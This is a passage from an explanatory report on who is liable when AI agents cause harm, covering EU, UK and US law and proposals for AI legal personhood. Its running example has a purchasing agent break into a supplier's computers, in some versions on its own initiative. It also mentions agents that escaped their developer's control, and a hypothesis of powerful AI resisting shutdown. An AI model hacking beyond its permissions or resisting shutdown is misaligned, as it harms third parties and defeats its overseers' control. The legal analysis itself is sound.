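A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the sensors or the software. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. People in charge of a vehicle can't claim for their own injuries if the accident happened wholly because they carelessly let it start driving itself when this wasn't appropriate.

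Most of this system is not yet operating. The 2018 Act's insurance rules have been in force since 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that officially count as self-driving. The 2024 Act needs further regulations before anyone can get an authorisation, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the immunity doesn't protect any driver yet, and nobody knows how well it will work.

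### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties mainly by role and by how the system is used. It sets strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must assess its risks, test it, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

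Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.
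- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, as a retailer would if it used a general office assistant to reject job applicants.

A deployer can therefore become responsible for a system's design without having trained the model. But allowing an agent to act without approval makes a deployer the provider only if the change meets one of these conditions.

The date when the Act's rules start to apply depends on the type of system. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit. Uuk explains that the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and that the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December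 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined, but the Act doesn't give victims a right to damages. Few of the Act's rules apply to the retailer's purchasing agent, because buying stock isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

### Product liability in the EU

Victims may be able to claim damages under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. Both hold the manufacturer of a defective product strictly liable. The new directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it on a disc or runs it in the cloud. If a defective model is a component of a larger product, the victim can claim against the maker of the model or the maker of the larger product.

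Manufacturers could once argue in their defence that a defect arose only after they had sold the product. The new directive limits that defence when the defect results from something still within the manufacturer's control, including updates, connected services, and a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Another company that substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

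The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features when judging whether it was defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought the manufacturer of the self-adjusting lift in his example might escape responsibility for this kind of behaviour.

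Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude it in some cases. This defence depends on the best knowledge available anywhere, so a developer can't rely on it just because its own staff didn't know.

A victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. This is difficult with AI, so the directive eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and it presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely.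 The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that someone else also contributed to the harm. Under this rule, if the jury in the Florida case found Tesla's car defective, Tesla would have had to pay the full compensation and then try to recover part of it from McGee.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data, but not for property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, or purely financial losses.

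Victims outside these limits have to rely mostly on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have required courts, in some cases, to presume that a party's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October.

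The withdrawal has become controversial again because of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Jahangir, several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, have talked about gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act's fines wouldn't compensate a company whose computers an agent broke into. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't either, and a model still in testing might not count as a product on the market.

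### Who would pay under the American proposals

The United States has no general statute on who pays for harm caused by an AI agent. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), however, Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several cases against AI companies, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed to hold these companies liable.

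Several proposals would give a clearer answer. None of them is law, and they differ in what a victim would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Mainly the developer | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or a dangerous defect |
| CLAIM Act draft (2026) | The developer | Harm, but not carelessness |
| SAFE AI Act draft (2026) | The developer | An unintended action by the model against a third party |
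| Catastrophic-harm model bill (2026) | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm caused by the model |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. A statement from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley (2025) compares AI to a toy car, noting that parents can sue the maker if the car breaks and injures a child. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a victim claiming defective design would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. The bill also allows claims for inadequate warnings and broken warranties, and strict liability claims for defective and unreasonably dangerous products.

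The lawyer Jamie Lanphear, who thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written, compares it to the new EU directive. Where a product breaks a safety rule, the directive presumes a defect but lets the manufacturer rebut this, whereas the bill would treat the product as defective without allowing a rebuttal. Under the bill, following the rules would only be evidence in the developer's favour. The bill also covers more kinds of harm, including financial and reputational injury. Lanphear criticises it for letting courts infer a defect from harm of a kind that "ordinarily" results from one. What a language model ordinarily does depends on its training, its safeguards and the prompt, so it's hard to say which failures are ordinary.

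Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system without authorisation or intentionally misuses it. The exception is that it may have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and it can then try to recover the money from the developer. If none of these conditions applies, the deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from the case.

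Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. By contrast, the Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking would hold a developer liable only if its safeguards weren't reasonable.

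The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, is mainly a regulatory bill. The outline that its sponsors published in November would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and let states adopt stricter rules (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

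Under the main US hacking law, a developer can defend itself by showing that nobody wanted the break-in. Because the SAFE AI draft uses the word "unintended", the same evidence would help the victim instead. A court would still have to decide whose intention counts, because when a user orders a break-in, the user intends it but the developer doesn't. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

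The fourth proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), is a model bill for state legislatures. It treats the development of frontier AI, the most powerful general-purpose models, like blasting or storing explosives. Courts have long imposed strict liability for such activities because they remain dangerous even when people take care. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets a high threshold. A model must have taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and must have caused at least one of the following in a single event or within 12 months:

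- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill rules out the defence that the model acted on its own, as California's section 1714.46 already does. It also makes the developer liable without proof of a defect, which the California statute doesn't do. Deployers and users are exempt from this form of liability, but victims could still sue them for negligence.

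The Future of Life Institute has a second model bill, based on product liability, for smaller harms. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the cost among themselves according to how much each contributed to the harm.

### Should liability move to developers as autonomy rises?

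In most of these proposals, the developer is liable however independently its agent works. Interface proposes shifting liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. Its brief sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and what the system can access. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and liability stays mostly with the user. At levels 3 and 4, liability begins to shift to developers. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, and developers bear most of the liability.

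The argument is roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Liability should fall on those who are best able to prevent the harm.
- Premise 2: The more an agent decides for itself, the less its user can control what it does.
- Premise 3: Developers can still build in limits, approval steps and ways to stop the agent.
- Conclusion: Liability should move from users to developers as autonomy rises.

This is partly consistent with the common intuition that a machine's independence excuses people, since it excuses the user to some extent. But the responsibility shifts to another human party, not to the machine. Interface also expects this to improve design. If a level 5 agent brings more liability than a level 3 or 4 agent, developers have a reason to offer agents that ask before they spend money.

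The brief is inconsistent about where responsibility starts to move. Its summary puts this at level 3, but its main text groups level 3 with the levels at which users are clearly in charge. The difference could decide a case about an agent that plans a purchase itself and then asks for approval. The UK Act avoids much of this difficulty because it has one main threshold, and the government determines whether a vehicle meets it before anyone uses the vehicle. No one authorises AI agents in this way, so under Interface's scheme a court would have to establish the agent's level after the harm. Interface acknowledges that researchers don't yet have good tests for determining an agent's level.

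Premise 2 is also weaker for agents than for cars. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't reprogram it, but a company that deploys an agent decides which accounts it can access and whether it needs approval for a payment. The retailer could change its purchasing agent from approver-level to observer-level by switching off a confirmation screen, and would then have less control over each order by its own choice. If this also reduced its liability, the retailer would have an incentive to supervise the agent less.

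Interface warns that applying "less control should lead to less liability" uncritically would encourage users to deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. It wants users to remain responsible for choosing a suitable agent and overseeing it. But its brief divides everyone into developers and users, and counts anyone who shapes what the agent can do as a developer. A retailer that connects a browser and an email account to a finished model could belong in either group. A better rule might distinguish control over the agent's individual actions, which autonomy reduces, from control over its permissions, which the retailer keeps.

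### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain start instead by asking whether there is anyone to hold accountable. Farrar describes their "canine agentic framework", which adapts the categories of medieval English animal law to classify AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether they have an accountable owner.

| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
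|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people copy and change |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

One approach to assigning liability compares AI systems to animals. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips, is an example of a Pomeranian. Taking those tips is illegal, and nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but the bodies behind such a system would have to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harmed. Systems classed as pit bulls need closer regulation, and their owners are liable when something goes wrong. Society tolerates foxes, though the creators of fox-like systems could be liable for extreme carelessness or for knowingly releasing a malicious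 model. The last category is wolves, which people killed in medieval England.

An advantage of the scheme is that nobody has to measure autonomy. A simple system that decides which patients a doctor sees first may need stricter rules than a very independent agent that organises holiday photos. The scheme is less useful when a system has several possible owners. A dog usually has one keeper, but the purchasing agent has a developer that trained it and a retailer that uses it, and the scheme doesn't specify how to divide liability between them.

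Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, because OpenAI's agents escaped their creators' control. But OpenAI clearly owned those agents, so they were more like dangerous dogs that got over the fence. The distinction matters because a company should remain accountable for its system even after losing control of it.

Keeping a wild animal is a traditional example of an activity that brings strict liability, which Lawfare contrasts with negligence in discussing AI developers. A zoo whose tiger escapes and mauls someone can't avoid liability by showing that tigers act independently, because their independence is a large part of the reason for the strict rule.

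### Models that nobody can recall

Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model. Its developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them, so a rule that bases liability on present control would assign the developer little liability. The rule would also give developers a reason to release weights to avoid responsibility for what their models do later.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects. These rules protect volunteers and give most victims someone to sue, but a victim may have no claim under the directive if the harm comes from a free copy that someone runs at home.

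The Future of Life Institute proposes nearly the opposite. For five years after releasing a model's weights, the developer would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm caused by the model or by versions derived from it. The developer would be liable because it controlled the decision to release the weights, even though it can't control the copies. This rule would give the developer a reason to test for dangerous uses before release, including with the safeguards removed. It might also end the release of the most powerful open models in any state that adopted it, because no developer could limit its liability once the weights were public. Researchers and small companies that rely on such models would be among those harmed.

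### What strict liability would change

A numerical example shows the difference between strict liability and negligence. Suppose 1,000 retailers use the same purchasing agent, which breaks into suppliers' systems three times a year and causes $100,000 of damage each time. A filter that costs the developer $50,000 a year would prevent two of the break-ins. A change in training that costs $60,000 a year would prevent the third, but only the developer knows the change is possible.

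Under a negligence rule, the developer should install the filter, because leaving it out would be careless and cost $200,000 a year in damages. But if no supplier could prove that changing the training was an option, the developer would have no financial reason to do it, and one supplier a year would lose $100,000 without compensation. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the third break-in as well, so it would save $40,000 a year by changing the training.

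The Future of Life Institute similarly argues that victims can't prove what went wrong if the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Disclosure rules such as the EU's can reduce this problem without strict liability, but a court may still struggle to judge whether a different training method would have worked.

Now suppose each retailer could have prevented all three break-ins with a permission setting that costs $10 a year. This would cost $10,000 in total, much less than the developer's two measures. If only the developer ever pays for break-ins, the retailers have little reason to use the setting. The developer could make it compulsory, or charge retailers more if they switch it off. But the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill would void any contract requiring retailers to cover the developer's losses, in order to protect smaller businesses. Negligence claims against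 careless deployers would keep some pressure on them to take precautions, so strict liability for developers works better alongside those claims than in place of them.

The main objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that even the AI LEAD Act, which mostly imposes liability only for carelessness or a defect, would set back American AI and the economy. In the example, if the third break-in could not have been prevented, strict liability would add $100,000 a year to the developer's costs, or $100 for each retailer. That seems affordable, and the suppliers were paying it before. The burden is heavier if losses are rare and very large, because a small developer may be unable to buy insurance against them. Interface notes that there is little conclusive evidence on how liability affects innovation.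 Liability might deter small companies, but it might also encourage safety research.

Developers might accept more liability if they knew what they had to do to avoid it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a California proposal, SB 813, that would have protected developers from some claims if they complied with standards set by third parties. Such protection gives companies certainty, but it also removes the incentive to do more than the standards require, and standards for AI agents can become outdated within months.

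Liability also gives a company little added incentive to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. A developer with $20 billion in assets has about the same amount to lose from a $20 billion disaster as from a $200 billion one. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects perverse, and that experts or government bodies need to check developers' precautions in advance. The UK combines both approaches for cars, with authorisation before use and insurance that pays after an accident.

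### The purchasing agent under two regimes

If the break-in happens in the EU and the purchasing agent came on the market in 2027, the agent is a product under the new directive, and a tendency to hack suppliers could well be a defect. But the supplier has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and its $100,000 loss is purely financial. Even if the supplier were a sole trader, the directive would not cover the price file, because it is data used for professional purposes. The supplier would have to sue the developer or the retailer under national law and probably prove fault, without the help that the withdrawn directive might have provided.

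The result would be different if the agent had also deleted a customer's family photographs. The customer could then claim compensation from the developer without proving carelessness, whether the agent had chosen to break in or the manager had ordered it to. If the manager had ordered it, the court would have to decide whether a model that obeys an order to hack is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If it isn't, the manager's order wouldn't reduce what the developer owes the customer.

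The AI LEAD Act, if Congress had passed it before the break-in, would let the supplier claim for its financial loss. The probable results are as follows:

| Version of the break-in | Developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The manager orders it | Liable if a reasonable design would have refused | Liable for intentional misuse |
| The agent chooses it as a means | Liable if a safer design was feasible | Probably dismissed from the case |
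| The agent also chooses the goal | Liable if a safer design was feasible | Probably dismissed from the case |

The bill doesn't mention the agent's autonomy as a reason to shift liability, but the retailer is in a better position if the agent chose the break-in itself, because the retailer then hasn't deliberately misused the agent or, presumably, modified it. This is true even if the retailer gave the agent far more access than it needed to order stock. The supplier could still sue the retailer for negligence under state law, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The supplier might need to rely on state law because the strongest evidence of carelessness could be the permissions the retailer gave the agent.

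## Whether an AI agent can bear legal duties itself

Under all of these rules, a person or company pays for what an AI agent does. A more radical rule would let the supplier sue the purchasing agent itself. A court would dismiss that case today, because a defendant has to be a legal person and an AI system isn't one. The agent couldn't own money to pay damages, and nobody could imprison it. But the law has given legal personhood to many things that aren't human, and it can grant only parts of that status.

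### Personhood in parts

On the traditional definition, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, including companies, cities and ships. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, compares this with a newer theory by the legal scholar Visa Kurki, who treats personhood as a bundle of "incidents", no single one of which is necessary or sufficient. Active incidents include being able to make contracts and being liable for a wrong. Passive incidents include owning property and counting as the victim of a crime.

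A baby can own a house but can't be convicted of a crime. Enslaved people in the United States were in nearly the opposite position, since the law generally denied that they were persons but still punished them for crimes. The law can therefore impose duties without granting rights, although slavery is an ugly precedent to follow if AI systems ever turn out to have interests of their own.

A company has many legal rights and duties. It can own property, sign contracts, sue and pay fines, but it can't vote or go to prison. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call such an entity a "juristic" person, whose rights exist for practical reasons, and contrast it with a natural person, whose basic rights are inalienable. Lawmakers could therefore make an AI system a juristic person without deciding whether the system is conscious or a moral agent.

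Companies can bear duties because they have their own money, an address where a claimant can deliver court papers, and managers who can change how the company operates. An AI agent has none of these unless somebody provides them. It may also be unclear what a claimant would be suing, since thousands of copies of the same model can run at once.

The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It treats programs as instruments of their users, and an unanticipated malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the failure of any other tool. A textbook by Kleinberger (2011) likewise explains that an organisation can be an agent but a machine can't, even when the machine serves as an intermediary. This partly helps victims. A retailer may argue that its human buyer exceeded their authority, but it can't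 make that argument about a program, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

The Restatement describes the law "at present" and doesn't bind courts, so a legislature or a court could take a different view.

### States that rule it out

In 2022, Idaho became the first US state to ban AI personhood. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and the environment, but preserves it for companies. Liebman recounts that the sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots; liability was not her main concern.

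The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI or ten other categories, including weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

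Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business or bearing liability, and it would hold their users liable (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill's sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill was also pending in June, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* listed it as still in its House committee.

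Counts of these bans differ because some laws only define a word. The Regulatory Review includes a 2023 North Dakota law, but Liebman points out that legislators had replaced its prohibition with a general definition of "person" for interpreting state statutes. In April 2026, Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that, as LegiList summarises it, excludes AI and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is preparing a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

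SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that many supporters of the bans fear companies would use AI personhood to evade responsibility. A ban prevents this, but it doesn't make anyone else liable. A retailer in Utah could still argue that nobody on its staff was careless. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review article, accepts the worry about liability but objects to making the laws permanent. He suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

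### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways to deal with harm caused by robots. One was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Others included compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a compensation fund that might limit the liability of manufacturers and owners who paid into it.

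More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of personhood suited them. A natural person's status would give robots human rights, while a company's status depends on humans to represent and direct it. The European Commission didn't take up the idea, and in 2020 Parliament itself rejected legal personality for AI.

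An electronic person would start with no money, so someone would have to fund it. If the retailer gave its purchasing agent $20,000 and the supplier could sue only the agent, the supplier would recover a fifth of its $100,000 loss. Compulsory insurance of $100,000 would cover the whole loss, but the retailer could hold that policy in its own name without the agent being a legal person. Personhood might still have a small advantage if the retailer went bankrupt, because money that belonged to the agent would be out of reach of the retailer's other creditors.

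### How far AI systems resemble companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List argues that companies and AI systems raise similar problems because both are non-human agents whose actions affect society. He tentatively concludes that some AI systems could qualify as responsible agents with limited rights and legal personhood. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their developers have made them capable of moral agency or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. The retailer could meet the second condition by accepting liability in advance and buying insurance, and the agent would not have to be a person.

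The comparison between AI agents and companies is weaker for deterrence. A fine gives a company's owners and managers a reason to change how it works, but a fine paid by an AI agent affects its behaviour only if the agent takes account of its budget or someone retrains it.

Suppose the purchasing agent does treat a fine as one more cost. The break-in saves $100,000, and the agent puts the chance of getting caught at 10%. A fine of F dollars has an expected cost of 0.1 × F, so the fine deters the agent only if

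0.1 × F > $100,000, or F > $1,000,000

An agent with $20,000 can't pay a fine that large. It can lose at most $20,000, so its expected cost is $2,000 and the break-in is still profitable on average.

### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which can have duties without being persons or having any rights. It also proposes that developers design agents to refuse to violate a core set of laws, even if their users insist. The aim is to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law out of loyalty to whoever gives them orders.

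The main advantage of giving AI agents legal duties is that it would be easier to hold companies liable for what their agents do. Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software that has no legal duties to break. If the law forbade AI agents to enter computers without authorisation, the purchasing agent's break-in would breach its own duty. A legislature could then make the retailer liable for that breach, as the retailer would be for an employee's. The developer could be separately liable for supplying an agent that readily broke the law.

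The agent would pay nothing, so compensation would still come from the companies or their insurers. Developers would have to train and test the agent for compliance rather than rely on fear of a penalty to deter it. Governments could require evidence of compliance before deployment, especially for agents that exercise official power.

Legal duties can be difficult for an AI agent to follow because law often requires judgement. A ban on entering someone else's computer is fairly clear, but an agent that has to decide whether a hard bargain amounts to fraud may get it wrong or refuse lawful work. Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour, so victims would still need someone to sue.

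It isn't clear whether states that ban AI personhood could adopt this plan. On the traditional definition, anything with even one legal duty is a person. The Utah Legislature (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other kind of person. A court could read a ban as covering only the full set of rights and obligations, which would allow a single duty, or as covering any of them.

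### Private-law rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider future AI systems that are powerful enough to threaten people and have goals that conflict with ours. People would want to shut down or retrain such a system, and it would have an incentive to resist, so each side might have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for certain injuries, so that both sides could gain more from trade than from conflict.

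In an example with invented numbers, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 0, so attacking is better whatever the other side does. If enforceable contracts let them trade, and this raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking is still better if the other side is about to attack, so contract rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

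An AI system with property could compensate its victims, and it would have something to lose. But a company could hand its riskiest work to a system with few assets and leave victims to sue the system instead of the company. Today's AI purchasing agent gains little from this proposal because it has no savings and may have no plans beyond the current task.

Hoel and Aguirre think that giving AI almost any rights would be a slippery slope towards disempowering humans. They would require natural persons to control AI systems. They would also require registration, and records of the systems' decisions that people can read in court, so that nobody can use AI to avoid liability.

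### Delaware's AI-run companies

Delaware is considering a compromise in which a company is the legal person and an AI agent manages it. Something similar already happens informally at a shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, within a supervised trial. Each AIC would have one owner, a person or a Delaware business. It could sue and be sued in its own name, and creditors or the state could ask a court to dissolve it if it acted unlawfully. Departing from the Restatement, the draft would make the AI manager the AIC's legal agent and require it to obey the AIC's operating agreement.

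It also deals with the missing state of mind by presuming that the AI agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. This resembles the ascribed intention that Ayres and Balkin recommend, but a federal court applying the US hacking law might not adopt a presumption from Delaware.

Supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that the new form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Victims do gain a defendant, but they may lose another. If the AIC has enough capital when the harm occurs, its owner isn't liable merely because the AIC was its instrument or its legal agent. Suppose the retailer had bought its stock through an AIC:

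| Version of the break-in | The AIC | The retailer, as owner |
|---|---|---|
| The manager orders it | Liable | Liable for using the AIC to break the law |
| The agent chooses it as a means | Liable, with intent presumed | Protected, unless an exception applies |
| The agent also chooses the goal | Liable, with intent presumed | Protected, unless an exception applies |

The exceptions cover an owner who knew or should have known that the AIC was doing business outside its stated purpose. The retailer would also remain liable under other law for its own conduct, such as carelessly giving the agent too much access. But the agent's independence would protect a retailer that had taken reasonable care, whereas the Restatement's view of software as a tool would not.

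The amount the supplier recovered would depend on the AIC's capital. Delaware's Secretary of State would set a minimum, and the AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that amount. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and the AIC has $60,000 in cash when the supplier wins $100,000, leaving it $40,000 short. To meet the capital rule again, the AIC would need more than $150,000, so the owner would have to add over $90,000. The draft requires owners to make such contributions and lets creditors enforce that requirement. But under the draft, owners also aren't personally liable for an AIC's debts, and a court would have to reconcile the two rules. If the contribution rule prevailed, owners would have much less protection than the liability rule suggests.

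On 19 November 2026, the proposal was still a draft, not yet introduced in the legislature. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that the plan's co-authors are the official who would run the trial and the founder of the firm building it. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Legal scholars have questioned who would be liable if an agent behaved badly, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

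Delaware could keep the AIC's duties and drop the owner's protection. It could also require insurance against the harm an AIC is likely to cause, which would pay victims even if the owner had no money left. Insurers could charge more for agents with a record of break-ins, giving owners a reason to choose safer ones. But insurers would struggle if one faulty model caused losses at thousands of companies on the same day, because insurance relies on most customers not claiming at once.

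The law already places duties on several parties for the same harm. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian, the driver's liability doesn't cancel the employer's, or the manufacturer's if the van's brakes were also defective. A statute could treat the purchasing agent's duty the same way, so that the supplier could still sue the retailer and the developer for the full $100,000.
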